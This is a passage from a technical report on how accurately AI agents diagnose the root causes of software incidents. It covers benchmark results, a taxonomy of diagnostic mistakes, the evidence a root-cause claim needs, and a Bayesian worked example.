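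Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure not carried over from older benchmarks. The agents correctly diagnosed between 15% and 51% of runs on these problems. In one problem, a disk intermittently fails to return data, but Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither looked at the disk. In others, an overload keeps itself going because the software retries requests that time out, and the retries cause more timeouts even after the original disturbance has ended. No agent identified both conditions that together sustained such an overload.

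These percentages are rough because they come from only thirteen problems. Claude Code even did better with noise (51%) than without it (38%), but the difference is five runs out of 39.

A system without a language-model agent has also done well on part of SREGym. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, a model that answers only by choosing from supplied options. An ordinary program collected evidence, summarised it by component and gave Jev a list of suspects. Jev picked a suspect and the observations that best supported that choice, and the program wrote the report. In October 2026, 80 of the pipeline's 105 diagnoses (76%) passed, with a median time of 14.6 seconds.

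The 105 diagnoses cover 21 faults, each run five times. The pipeline got 16 of the faults right every time and five wrong every time, so running a diagnosis again would not have exposed a mistake. The repetitions also add almost no evidence about how the pipeline would do on new faults. Treating the 21 faults as the sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 89% for its accuracy.

*ITBench-AA* (2026) tests newer language models on 59 incidents in Kubernetes systems. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, prepared the incidents with IBM. Agents search saved logs, metrics, traces and configuration files, then list the objects they identify as causes of the failure. An agent that misses any cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct. For example, an agent that lists both causes of a failure and two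 wrong objects scores 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The top score has risen since the benchmark launched in May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, but the best model still loses more than 40% of the available marks.

Longer investigations don't reliably produce better diagnoses. At launch, GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30%. According to Artificial Analysis, models that investigated for too long tended to add side effects of the failure to their lists of causes.

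### Why the figures can't be pooled

These tests differ too much for their results to be averaged into a single error rate. For example, Rootly, which sells incident-management software, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% on SRE-skills-bench, a set of questions about reliability work. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the same model named the faulty service in 90.0% of cases. On SREGym, its diagnoses were right in 51.5% to 72.6% of runs, depending on the agent software and the noise. All three results can be accurate, because answering questions about operations is easier than investigating a failure, and naming a service is easier than explaining what is wrong with it.

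The main tests compare as follows:

| Test | What the agent works from | What counts as correct | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diviner | Live data at Meta | The specific mechanism, in free text | 45% |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Recorded responses from twelve tools | Component and fault type, chosen from lists | 21% to 78% |
| SREGym | A running system | A free-text diagnosis that passes a nine-question checklist | 38% to 73% |
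| OpenRCA | Half an hour of recorded telemetry | Every requested detail, with onset to within a minute | 10% to 47% for the newer systems above |
| ITBench-AA | Files saved during an incident | All causes, with marks lost for extra ones | Up to 56% |

Cloud-OpsBench's answer lists can raise scores by making guessing easier, but fixed labels can also lower them. Clark and colleagues found that benchmarks with fixed labels often marked correct diagnoses as wrong because the wording didn't match.

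Researchers also disagree about whether agents should investigate recordings or running systems. Clark and colleagues argue that a recording reduces troubleshooting to reading logs, because the agent can't change anything and observe how the system responds. Wang and colleagues object that the same injected fault may be mild in one live run and severe in the next, so two agents may face different incidents. Both arguments are sound. Recordings are better for ranking models, while a running system with noise is closer to what an agent will face in production.

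The way a benchmark injects faults matters too. Clark and colleagues criticise benchmarks, including Cloud-OpsBench, that use tools to produce symptoms such as delayed packets instead of creating a defect that would cause them. Their criticism applies to GPT-5's score of zero on hard TrainTicket faults, because those cases contain no wrong setting or faulty line of code for an agent to find. In production, a slow network usually has a cause that leaves traces, and that cause might be a failing cable or a changed route. GPT-5 couldn't trace spreading slowness to its source in these cases, but its score may exaggerate how often it would fail in production.

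When agents give free-text diagnoses, their scores can depend on the judge. In SREGym, Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. A diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, Sonnet's verdicts matched a human expert's in 95 cases, but GPT-5.4's matched in only 85, so changing the judge could move an agent's score by several points. Sonnet was also judging agents that ran on Sonnet, and language models tend to favour their own output, but its close match with the expert suggests that this bias was small here.

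Comparing wording automatically is a much worse way to score a diagnosis. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They gave language models each incident's title and a short summary, asked for the root cause, and compared the answers with the published causes using several standard measures of text similarity. BLEU and ROUGE score shared words and phrases, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings.

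One of the incidents stopped Google customers from attaching files to support requests in July 2022. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers. A model instead blamed the service, programming interface or database that handled uploads. This wrong answer scored well because it shared terms such as "file upload" and "users" with the correct explanation.

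Tran and colleagues give a more general reason for such scores. Engineers often describe a root cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the visible failure and B is the fault. The summary already contains A, so a model can copy half of the expected sentence without identifying the cause. In the ticket seller's case, "purchases failed due to the 09:10 deployment" and "purchases failed due to the seat map" share most of their words.

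The researchers also checked 375 predicted root causes from three models by hand. They judged 99 (26.4%) correct, and only seven of those matched the published cause precisely. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, got 34 of its 125 right, but its average BERTScore across the five sources was between 80 and 82 out of 100. Reading that score as accuracy would make the model seem about three times as reliable as it was.

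These models had no telemetry and no tools, so the 26.4% isn't an estimate of how well investigating agents perform. The models often had too little information to identify a cause, yet they declined to answer in only 16 of the 375 cases and gave a wrong cause in 260.

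## How wrong diagnoses come about

An investigating agent can go wrong when it chooses what to query, runs the query, reads the result, links a cause to the symptoms or decides to stop. A mistake at one step often carries over into the next, so one bad query can lead to a convincing argument for the wrong cause.

Wang and colleagues sorted the mistakes behind wrong diagnoses in Cloud-OpsBench into four groups. In a search-control failure, the agent investigates in the wrong direction or stops too early or too late. In a tool-grounding failure, its query doesn't test what it meant to test. In an evidence-grounding failure, it finds useful evidence but misreads it or gives it too little weight. In a target-resolution failure, it blames the wrong component or confuses the fault with a similar one. The researchers chose a varied set of investigations, so the groups show what can go wrong but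 not how often.

Lu and colleagues counted mistakes in their August 2026 study of 5,000 investigations. Two of them independently coded all 154 wrong diagnoses by ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent that they ran on two models, and found the same set of mistakes in 144. They distinguish three families: evidence the agent never gathered, evidence it misread, and reasoning not tied to any particular piece of evidence. Sorted by step, the mistakes are:

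| Step | Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 wrong diagnoses) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 wrong diagnoses) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing what to query | Did not test a link that the fault supposedly crossed | 54% | 68% |
| | Did not check the resources or state of a specific component | 34% | 64% |
| | Did not compare with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| | Did not look below the service level for the failing part | 18% | 16% |
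| | Did not check that the cause came before the symptom | 4% | 9% |
| | Did not check whether similar services showed the same signal | 2% | 25% |
| Running the query | Gave up on a source after an error or empty result | 0% | 13% |
| Reading the result | Confused the two sides of a call between services | 86% | 62% |
| | Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Linking cause to effect | Invented a causal state outside the permitted list | 82% | 20% |
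| | Trusted the most conspicuous anomaly | 42% | 33% |
| Deciding to stop | Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |

Most investigations contained several mistakes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Sonnet's percentages cover fewer failures than Qwen's, so its percentage for confusing the two sides of a call is higher even though it made that mistake in 43 investigations and Qwen made it in 64. Sonnet skipped fewer checks, so a larger share of its remaining failures came from misreading what it had found.

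### Choosing what to query

In one test incident, researchers overloaded a disk under TiKV, the storage layer of an online shop's database. The only outward sign was that some requests slowed down. ThinkDepth.ai, running on Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (a model from February 2026), blamed the shop's advertising service and never investigated the storage layer. The advertising service produces alarming signals all the time, which a comparison with a healthy period would have shown.

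Models differ in how widely they search. Lu and colleagues found that Sonnet checked the resources of specific components in 83% of its investigations. Qwen, which mostly kept searching logs and traces, did so in only 17%. On faults involving resources such as memory or processor time, Sonnet named the right service in 94% of cases and Qwen in 75%. The gap was smaller on network faults, where Sonnet was right in 89% of cases and Qwen in 82%.

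An agent may also fail to use one result to choose its next query. For example, after finding that connections between services work normally, it should look at how the gateway routes requests, but Wang and colleagues saw agents that never did. Sonnet acted on at least part of the previous result in 54% of its rounds, compared with 25% for Qwen.

### Running the query

A query can work as designed and still produce misleading evidence. Wang and colleagues describe agents that test whether a service accepts connections but specify the wrong port. The connection fails because nothing is listening on that port, but the agents treat the failure as a symptom of the incident and cite it to support a wrong diagnosis.

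The test ran and the connection failed, but only because of the agent's mistake. By contrast, in the TrainTicket case where the login service used the wrong database port, the agent tested port 34001 because the application was set to use it, so the refused connection was part of the real failure. The error message could look the same in both cases, so a responder has to compare the port in the test with the one the application uses.

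The same thing can happen with a misspelt service name or a search of the wrong part of the system. An agent may also stop using a useful source after a failed query. In 13 of its 104 wrong diagnoses, Qwen dropped a source after an error or an empty result and missed the decisive evidence there.

### Reading the result

A crashed program writes no logs, so an agent that searches for its errors and finds none may conclude that the program is fine, even though the missing logs are a symptom of the crash. Wang and colleagues saw agents overlook missing logs, missing pods and Kubernetes Services with no pods behind them, because they treated an empty result as no evidence.

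The most common misreading in Lu and colleagues' table involves calls between services. A trace may show that one service waited a long time for another, but the wait alone doesn't establish which is at fault. The ticket seller's failed purchase spent 29 of its 30 seconds waiting for a database connection. An agent could conclude that the database was slow, when the seat map code in the booking service was holding the connections open.

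Agents also give too little weight to explicit error messages. In some Cloud-OpsBench cases, Kubernetes had already reported that a program couldn't start because a secret (a stored password or key) was missing, but the agent went on to check unrelated resources. Text in logs or tickets can also mislead an agent.

### Linking cause to effect

One TrainTicket fault makes the shared database reject every write. Customers see failed payments. The payment service depends on the order service, whose logs contain the rejected writes. An agent that follows this trail has chosen good queries and read the logs correctly, but it still has to realise that the fault is in the database and not in the order service. Wang and colleagues found that some agents blamed the service that logged a database error instead of the database. When a gateway was at fault, some blamed the business services that no longer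 received the right requests.

Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running at Anthropic, explains in the March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude has repeatedly made a mistake of this kind about its own servers. When Claude answers a prompt, the servers save intermediate results in a KV cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new piece of the answer. If the cache breaks, the servers suddenly have to reprocess many prompts.

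On Palcuie's graphs of these outages, requests roughly double when errors appear, and then both fall together. Every time he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that demand had risen and that he should add servers. In fact, the broken cache had caused the extra load. Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times. Adding the explanation to Claude's standing instructions helps with this type of outage, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in other situations. He also worries that a new colleague would believe the capacity explanation straight away.

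Palcuie doesn't name the version of Claude that made these diagnoses, but it must have been older than the models of late 2026. He rates Claude much more highly at gathering data than at diagnosis. On New Year's Eve 2025, he asked it about server errors affecting Claude Opus 4.5. It found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images, that about 200 accounts were sending them, and that someone had created roughly 4,000 similar accounts. Claude concluded this was fraud, whereas Palcuie says he would have treated it as an ordinary bug. In an interview published by QCon London (2026), he said that the model sometimes finds a problem faster than an engineer can and sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior".

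An agent can also get the diagnosis wrong by blaming whichever component became abnormal first, on the reasoning that a cause comes before its effects. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, published in July 2026, tested GPT-5.2 with and without an instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly. The model solved 11 of 78 OpenRCA cases with the instruction and 19 without it. Its typical error in estimating when the fault occurred was also smaller without the instruction, at 34 seconds instead of 700.

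The paper suggests that the earliest anomaly in a case often comes from the previous injected fault, whose effects are still visible in the first minutes. It did not test this explanation, and the comparison is based on one run. But live systems also often have leftover problems, so the first abnormal reading before an outage may be unrelated to it.

### Deciding to stop

An agent that stops too early has usually accepted the first plausible explanation. In Cloud-OpsBench, some agents found one abnormal pod or service and reported it without checking alternatives. GPT-5 averaged fewer than six steps per OnlineBoutique case. It almost never repeated a query, and most of its queries produced useful evidence, but it often stopped before making all the necessary checks.

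Similarly, Palcuie reports that when he gives Claude the time of an incident and access to a record of recent changes, it says it has found the root cause. He answers that it has found three possible causes, which someone now has to investigate.

Other agents investigate for too long. Some saw that Kubernetes was configured to run zero copies of a service, which fully explained the outage, but kept querying. The small model Qwen3-8B averaged almost 16 steps on OnlineBoutique, and 45% of its queries exactly repeated earlier ones.

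In Lu and colleagues' study, ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen used an average of 51 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 43 when it was right. With Sonnet, the averages were 38 and 31, respectively. Harder faults probably take longer to investigate, so the extra rounds may not have caused the failures.

### Which mistakes predict a wrong answer

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested how different reasoning mistakes relate to the final answer. They simplified the task so that most failures would come from the model's reasoning. Conventional software picked out abnormal logs, metrics and traces and turned them into alerts. The agents received these alerts and could use six simple tools to look up how the system's parts were connected.

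In 48,000 runs, the researchers tested six open models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, on 300 faults in two applications. In some runs the model answered in a single pass, in some it alternated between reasoning and tool calls, and in others it made a plan first. The researchers also varied the input format and left out one kind of telemetry at a time.

Each run had to produce three ranked hypotheses. With the best combination of model and method, these included the right component and fault type in only 36% of cases on one application and 9% on the other.

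GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the runs for 16 types of reasoning failure, which the researchers had defined by reading other runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of GPT-5's assessments and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, which indicates very close agreement.

The average run contained about five types of failure. The most common group was poorly supported hypotheses. Models cited evidence that didn't exist, relied on evidence too weak for the claim, put events in the wrong order, or asserted causal links that neither the alerts nor the system map supported.

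The best predictors of a wrong answer were mostly different:

- Anchoring, where the agent settles on one hypothesis early and neglects the alternatives.
- Stalling, where it repeats plans or reasoning without making progress.
- Arbitrary selection of evidence, where it picks some alerts and ignores others without a systematic reason.
- Failure to update, where it keeps a claim after later results contradict it.

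Runs with one of these present were at least 45% less likely to be right, and their share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. This is a correlation, and a difficult fault could cause both the stalling and the wrong answer.

Runs that relied on weak evidence were somewhat more likely to be correct, but this doesn't show that weak evidence is harmless. Riddell and colleagues attribute the result to their scoring, which counted a run as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right and as flawed if any was flawed. A run in which the model gave the right answer and two weak guesses therefore counted as both correct and flawed.

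Stalling and similar breakdowns varied widely between models and were much more frequent in some of the smaller ones. Mistakes specific to diagnosis, such as misreading a metric or blaming the component that showed the symptom, varied much less. Using a more capable model may therefore do less to reduce them, and Sonnet's misreadings in Lu and colleagues' study also suggest this.

Leaving out traces often improved the agents' diagnoses, by up to six or seven percentage points, although leaving out metrics typically made them 7 to 15 points worse at locating the fault. Riddell and colleagues noticed that agents given trace alerts concentrated on which service called which and ignored other connections, such as which programs shared a machine.

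### How much better instructions help

Lu and colleagues used their list of mistakes to build DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that they add to an existing agent. Before the first query, DiagGuard gives the agent an overview of what the data contains and a checklist of evidence that agents tend to skip or misread. When the agent drafts a conclusion, DiagGuard makes it reconcile the draft with the evidence it has gathered.

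The researchers tested 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, using Qwen3.5-Plus and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. DiagGuard raised the share of correctly located faults in all of them, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both come from a set of only 57 incidents, so the smallest means the agent located the fault in two more incidents. The agent with the largest gain had located just 3.5% of the faults without DiagGuard.

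A test with 400 incidents and five runs per configuration gives a steadier estimate. In that test, DiagGuard raised ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy with Doubao from 43.5% to 52.5%, so almost half of the agent's answers were still wrong. The agent also used 80% more tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of running a model).

DiagGuard did more to make agents gather evidence than to help them interpret it. Across the 57 incidents, the share of investigations that left a claimed link between services untested fell from 57% to 45%, and the share that gave up on a source after an error or empty result fell from 15% to 5%. The share that confused the calling service with the one it called went from 12% to 14%, a change small enough to be chance. An agent can follow a checklist's reminder to fetch a trace and still misread which service made the call.

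The mix of mistakes in wrong diagnoses depended more on the agent software than on the model, both with and without DiagGuard. When the same software ran on a different model, the mix stayed similar.

### Faulty reasoning or missing data

Some wrong diagnoses aren't the agent's fault, because the telemetry doesn't contain the answer. The July study of OpenRCA tried to separate these from reasoning errors. For each of 70 cases, the study gave a second agent the correct answer and asked it to build a chain of evidence for it. If the necessary signal was available and the first agent had gone wrong anyway, the failure was classed as a reasoning gap, and if the second agent couldn't find the signal anywhere, it was classed as data ambiguity.

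The data showed abnormal metrics for the faulty component in 69 of the 70 cases, and in 65 of those, some of the abnormal metrics occurred within a minute of the fault's true start. Yet GPT-5.2 solved only 12 of the 70. Missing data was more often a problem for identifying the type of fault than the component, and the type was also the part of the answer that the agent most often got wrong.

These figures probably understate how often the data was insufficient, because it's easier to find evidence for an answer one already knows. Someone told that the seat map caused the ticket seller's outage would quickly notice that connections began to climb a minute after the flag went on. Without that hint, the same metric could fit anything else that started around 09:40. The authors therefore treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum. Two reliability engineers largely agreed with a sample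 of the classifications, but they had also seen the answers.

A comparison within the same study avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 solved 11 of the 78 cases from the other deployment with the original instructions. It solved 33 from the same telemetry when it had rules learned from past mistakes and no fixed procedure. The data was therefore good enough for this model in at least 22 of the original 67 failures, about a third. The remaining failures could be due to either problem.

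Production data may have larger gaps, judging by Diviner's weak results on memory leaks and experiments. A responder who re-examines the same data can correct faulty reasoning but can't recover a measurement that nobody recorded.

### Signs a responder can look for

Some mistakes are visible in the agent's report, while others show up only in the list of queries it ran. No single mistake proves that a diagnosis is wrong, because agents also make mistakes on the way to correct answers. Several types of mistake together are a stronger warning than one. In the 57 incidents Lu and colleagues studied, wrong diagnoses made without DiagGuard involved an average of 3.3 types of mistake, compared with 0.7 for correct ones.

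| Where the mistake enters | What to look for | How it might look in the ticket seller's outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing what to query | The agent examined only the services that raised alerts, or only one kind of change. It made no comparison with a healthy period. | The report lists recent deployments but no feature flags. |
| Running the query | The main evidence is an error from the agent's own test, or the port, name or time range in the query doesn't match the incident. | The agent queried database metrics only from 09:50, after the connections had already climbed. |
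| Reading the result | The report calls a component healthy because it found no data, or treats time spent waiting as proof of which side is slow. | The report blames the database because purchases waited 29 seconds for a connection. |
| Linking cause to effect | The report blames the component that logged the error, or relies on two measurements rising together without explaining how one affected the other. | The report blames the 09:10 deployment but doesn't explain why connections began to climb only at 09:41. |
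| Deciding to stop | The agent's first suspect is also its conclusion, with no alternatives considered. Contrary results go unmentioned, or the same query appears again and again. | The agent suspected the deployment from the start and never considered another cause. |

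## What evidence to require for a root-cause claim

A report can have none of these warning signs and still give the on-call engineer no way to check it. For example, an agent might claim that the 09:10 deployment exhausted the connection pool and include three accurate graphs, but omit the queries behind them and not mention other possible causes. Before relying on the claim, the engineer needs to see the evidence and work out whether another cause would explain it equally well.

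### What a responder should be able to inspect

Every factual statement in the agent's report should link to the query that produced it. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, a coding assistant from AWS, and links each claim it posts on a ticket to its query. An engineer can then check whether the query covered the right system and period, and can run it again.

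Ghosh and colleagues' Diviner also saves the circumstances of each query. Each record contains the observation or a way to retrieve it, the target and time range, the system that supplied the data, the plan step that called for the query, and whether the query worked. Interpretations go into separate findings, which must cite at least one of these records. In the ticket seller's outage, the engineer can accept the observation that "open connections reached their limit at 09:50" and still doubt the interpretation that "the new version used them up."

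The report should also set out the causal chain link by link, the rival explanations, how the agent ruled them out, and what it still doesn't know. At 09:58, a good report on the ticket seller's outage might have contained these entries:

| What to ask for | Entry in the report |
| --- | --- |
| Query, target and time range | Open connections to the booking database, minute by minute, 09:00 to 09:55 |
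| Raw result | Flat until 09:40, climbing from 09:41, at the limit from 09:50 |
| Causal chain | Customers open the seat map, its code opens connections and doesn't close them, the pool fills up, purchases time out |
| Links not yet observed | No query has shown the seat map leaving a connection open |
| Rivals ruled out, and how | A surge in customers: purchase attempts match those of the previous Tuesday |
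| Rivals still open | The 09:10 deployment, if its fault took half an hour to show |
| Next test | Turn off the flag, restart the service and watch open connections for 15 minutes |

This report doesn't establish the cause, but the engineer would know what to try and which result to look for.

An agent may leave out evidence against its answer unless it is required to report it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes agents that diagnose software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Each must enter at least one piece of evidence against its explanation or state that it found none. An agent could meet this rule without searching much, but if it reports finding none, a responder can check the list of queries to see whether it looked.

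An agent's report should also include the competing hypotheses it couldn't rule out. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that breaks each hypothesis into claims it can check and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. If the agent can't settle the case, it labels the investigation "stalled" and reports its leading explanation, the remaining alternatives, the conflicting findings and the next check to run.

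One of their test cases was a real incident in a very large data centre that involved a surge of connections, heavy load and storage problems. A version of the agent without these records marked the case as resolved and blamed an overloaded disk. The full version leaned towards a flood of connections overwhelming the application. It noted a finding that weakened the storage explanation, but ended as stalled because it still needed one check to rule out the closest alternative. The second report is more useful to an engineer than a confident answer that omits the conflicting evidence, because it includes the check that still needs to be done.

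Across 66 real incidents, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model and GPT-5.4 as the judge, the final diagnoses scored 57.7 with the records and 51.0 without them. Investigations with the records took about 45% longer. On a subset of ten incidents, Bi and colleagues removed the links between findings and evidence. The diagnosis score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1, but the investigation score fell from 53.8 to 35.4. Ten incidents are too few to measure either effect precisely, but the result suggests that an agent can write an almost equally convincing answer without traceable evidence, so a responder can't judge the evidence from the answer alone.

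### When a query result counts as evidence

Ghosh and colleagues sort the results of Diviner's queries into four outcomes, with a rule for each:

| Outcome | What it is worth | Example from the ticket seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data returned | It may support or refute a claim, once the agent has checked its source, target and period. | Open connections climbed from 09:41. |
| Valid empty result | It may count against a claim, but only within the scope of the query. | The booking service had no deployments between 09:15 and 09:52. |
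| Invalid or denied request | It is no evidence. The agent should correct the request or report the missing permission. | The agent has no permission to read the history of feature flags. |
| Timeout, throttling or failure of the data source | It is no evidence. The agent should keep the failure on record. | A search of the seat map's logs times out. |

The program around the model enforces part of this. It keeps failed queries in the investigation record but doesn't let them support or refute a hypothesis. The model can still choose the wrong query or misread a valid result, and the saved details help a reviewer find these mistakes.

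Empty results need the most care. Suppose an agent searches for flag changes between 09:45 and 09:52 and finds none. The result is correct, but the product manager switched on the seat map at 09:40. If the report then states that "no feature flags changed", it wrongly extends a result about seven minutes to the whole outage. Responders should therefore require reports to state what range was searched whenever they say something wasn't found, as in "no flag changes between 09:45 and 09:52".

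A partial result can show that one event happened, but it can't rule out others. If a log search stops after the first 1,000 lines, any error it found is real, but other errors may lie further on. Old data can also mislead if it's mistaken for current data, so Ghosh and colleagues don't let Diviner reuse saved query results by default.

### What a past incident can contribute

Agents often search old incident reports for cases that resemble the current one. At Meta, Ghosh and colleagues found that incidents with the same symptoms, a sudden rise in rejected requests and repeated process crashes, had different causes. Some came from a failure in another service, others from test traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in an incompatible format. An agent that found one of these incidents by its symptoms and copied its conclusion would often be wrong.

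Diviner's index describes each incident's context, symptoms, cause and remedy separately, so a search by symptoms can return incidents with different causes, along with the evidence used to tell those causes apart. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that responders can reuse the earlier line of investigation and its tests, but not the earlier answer.

If the ticket seller's connection pool filled up again a month later, the old report would give the agent good reason to check the seat map first. The agent would still have to find out whether the flag was on and whether the seat map was holding connections open, because the developers might have fixed that fault weeks earlier.

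Past incidents also show how often each kind of cause occurs. If recent deployments caused 30 of a company's last 100 outages, 30% is a reasonable starting estimate, before looking at current data, of the chance that a deployment caused the next one. This estimate depends on the old reviews being right. If teams tended to blame deployments because they are easy to find, the agent will start with the same bias.

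### Evidence that separates rival causes

A discriminating test is an observation or action whose result would differ depending on which candidate cause is true. The time when connections began to climb helped distinguish between the deployment and the seat map, since a leak that started at 09:10 should have shown up before 09:41. The full connection pool at 09:58 was alarming, but it didn't help distinguish between them because either could have filled it.

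Agents are bad at working out such predictions. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, on simulated gene networks. Each network had one hidden fault that the model had to name. To find it, the model could raise, lower or block the activity of individual genes and observe the effects.

When experiments could distinguish the true fault from other possible faults, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. To find out why, the researchers gave all seven models the same 43 records of experiments, each with two candidate faults. The models chose the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases when the record also stated what result each fault would produce in every experiment, but in only 51% to 74% when it didn't.

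A responder can require a report to state, for each important piece of evidence, what the agent would expect to see under its own explanation and under the main rival. If the two predictions are the same, the evidence doesn't help to choose between them. When two faults in the gene-network study predicted results too close together to tell apart, the models recognised that the evidence was useless in only 30% to 53% of cases, and usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer. Gene networks aren't computer systems, and these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, but requiring the predictions takes little effort.

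This section lists five common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, based on how well they usually distinguish between rival explanations. A very clear result of a weaker kind can still outweigh a doubtful result of a stronger kind.

A change made shortly before an outage is worth investigating, but the timing could be a coincidence. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames bot management system for yesterday's widespread outage* reports that when Cloudflare's network began to fail on 18 November 2025, engineers first suspected an attack, especially after the company's status page went offline too. That page ran on separate computers and had failed for an unrelated reason. Cloudflare traced the network outage to a change in database permissions, which had doubled the size of a file that its software distributed across the network.

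**A cause should explain where the problem occurs and where it doesn't.** One agent in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* uses Kepner-Tregoe analysis, which compares where and when a problem occurred with where and when it could have occurred but didn't.

Somarouthu gives an example from Kiro in which an alarm on a newly added model looked like a capacity shortage affecting the whole model. The agent matched the errors to records of where their requests had gone and found that 96.5% came from two serving cells, which are isolated parts of the system that handle requests. Somarouthu says the other cells had no errors, so the remaining 3.5% were perhaps errors that the agent couldn't match to a cell. A shortage across the whole model should have affected the other cells too.

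This comparison is informative only if the other cells also handled a substantial share of the traffic. If two cells had handled 96.5% of the requests, they would have produced about 96.5% of the errors under almost any explanation, so a responder should ask for error rates as well as counts. The match in scope also did not establish the mechanism. The agent's remaining hypothesis was that the cells had uneven quotas, and checking it exposed a hidden bug in another system that Kiro depends on.

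The claim shouldn't be narrower than the evidence supports. Riddell and colleagues count it as an error if an agent blames one copy of a service when the alerts affect the whole service and nothing distinguishes that copy from the others.

A **confirmed mechanism** is one where the agent has observed each link between the fault and the symptoms, which is close to what evidence closure requires. For the ticket seller, the agent would have to see the seat map's code open connections, those connections stay open after customers closed the page, and purchases wait because no connections were free. Another fault may still be undiscovered, so the evidence would also have to show that the leak was large enough to account for the full pool.

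**A partial rollback with a comparison group** can test whether a deployment caused the incident. Engineers return some servers to the old version and restart others on the new one. If only the first group recovers, neither the restart nor a general improvement explains the difference. The test works only if one group can fail without the other. The ticket seller's requests all share one pool of connections, so a leak on the new-version servers would also leave the old-version servers without connections. Both groups would keep failing, and engineers would wrongly rule out a faulty deployment.

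**Reproduction of the fault.** Engineers cause the same symptoms on purpose, preferably in a test system. They might switch on the seat map there, open and close a few pages, and watch the connections accumulate. This shows that the seat map *can* fill the pool, but not that it did so on Tuesday morning. Combined with a rollback or similar test in production, it's very strong evidence, because engineers have made the problem both appear and disappear. In Gogleva and colleagues' experiments, agents that had pushed the faulty component in both directions identified it in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for those that had pushed it in only one. Some agents may have tested the component more thoroughly because they already suspected it, so the method may explain only part of the difference.

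### How far the evidence should move a responder

A responder can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much a piece of evidence should change their mind. Suppose a parcel company runs its tracking page on 20 servers, each of which can fail separately. At 14:00, requests start failing on all of them. An agent blames a new version the company deployed at 13:20.

In 30% of the company's similar outages, the cause was a deployment within the preceding hour. This is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the evidence. It is easiest to work with as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

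0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

The first piece of evidence is that there was a deployment in the preceding hour. If such a deployment caused the outage, the probability of finding one is 1. If something else did, there may still have been one by chance. The company averages 0.5 deployments an hour, and if they happen at random times, the chance of at least one in any given hour is:

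1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.393, or about 2.54. The odds that the agent is right rise from 0.429 to 0.429 × 2.54 = 1.09, which is a probability of 1.09 / 2.09, or 52%.

At a busier company, the same coincidence would be even weaker evidence. With four deployments an hour, the chance of finding one in the preceding hour is 98% whatever the cause, so the probability would stay at about 30%. Checking more kinds of changes also weakens the evidence. If deployments and changes to flags, configuration files and database settings each happen at random, an average of once every two hours, an agent that checks all four will find at least one change in 86% of hours, even when there is no outage.

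The engineer now returns five servers to the old version, restarts five others on the new one and leaves the rest alone. Only the five on the old version recover. She estimates the probability of this result at 0.9 if the deployment was the cause and 0.05 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, so the odds become 1.09 × 18 = 19.6, and the probability rises to 95%.

Other results, or a weaker test, would have led to different conclusions:

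| What the engineer sees | Probability if the deployment was the cause | Probability if it wasn't | Probability that it was, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the servers on the old version recover | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Any other result of the same test | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% |
| She rolls back all 20 servers at once, and they recover | 0.9 | 0.6 | 62% |

The last row is based on the assumption that restarting the servers would have cleared the symptoms in 60% of outages with another cause. A full rollback can therefore end the outage and still leave considerable doubt about its cause. The comparison group removes much of that doubt, but it leaves some servers on a possibly faulty version for a few more minutes.

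The result depends on her estimates of 0.9 and 0.05. If she thought there was a 20% chance that only the servers on the old version would recover for some other reason, the final probability would be 83% instead of 95%. She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Ten graphs that all change at 14:00 may show only that the outage began at 14:00.

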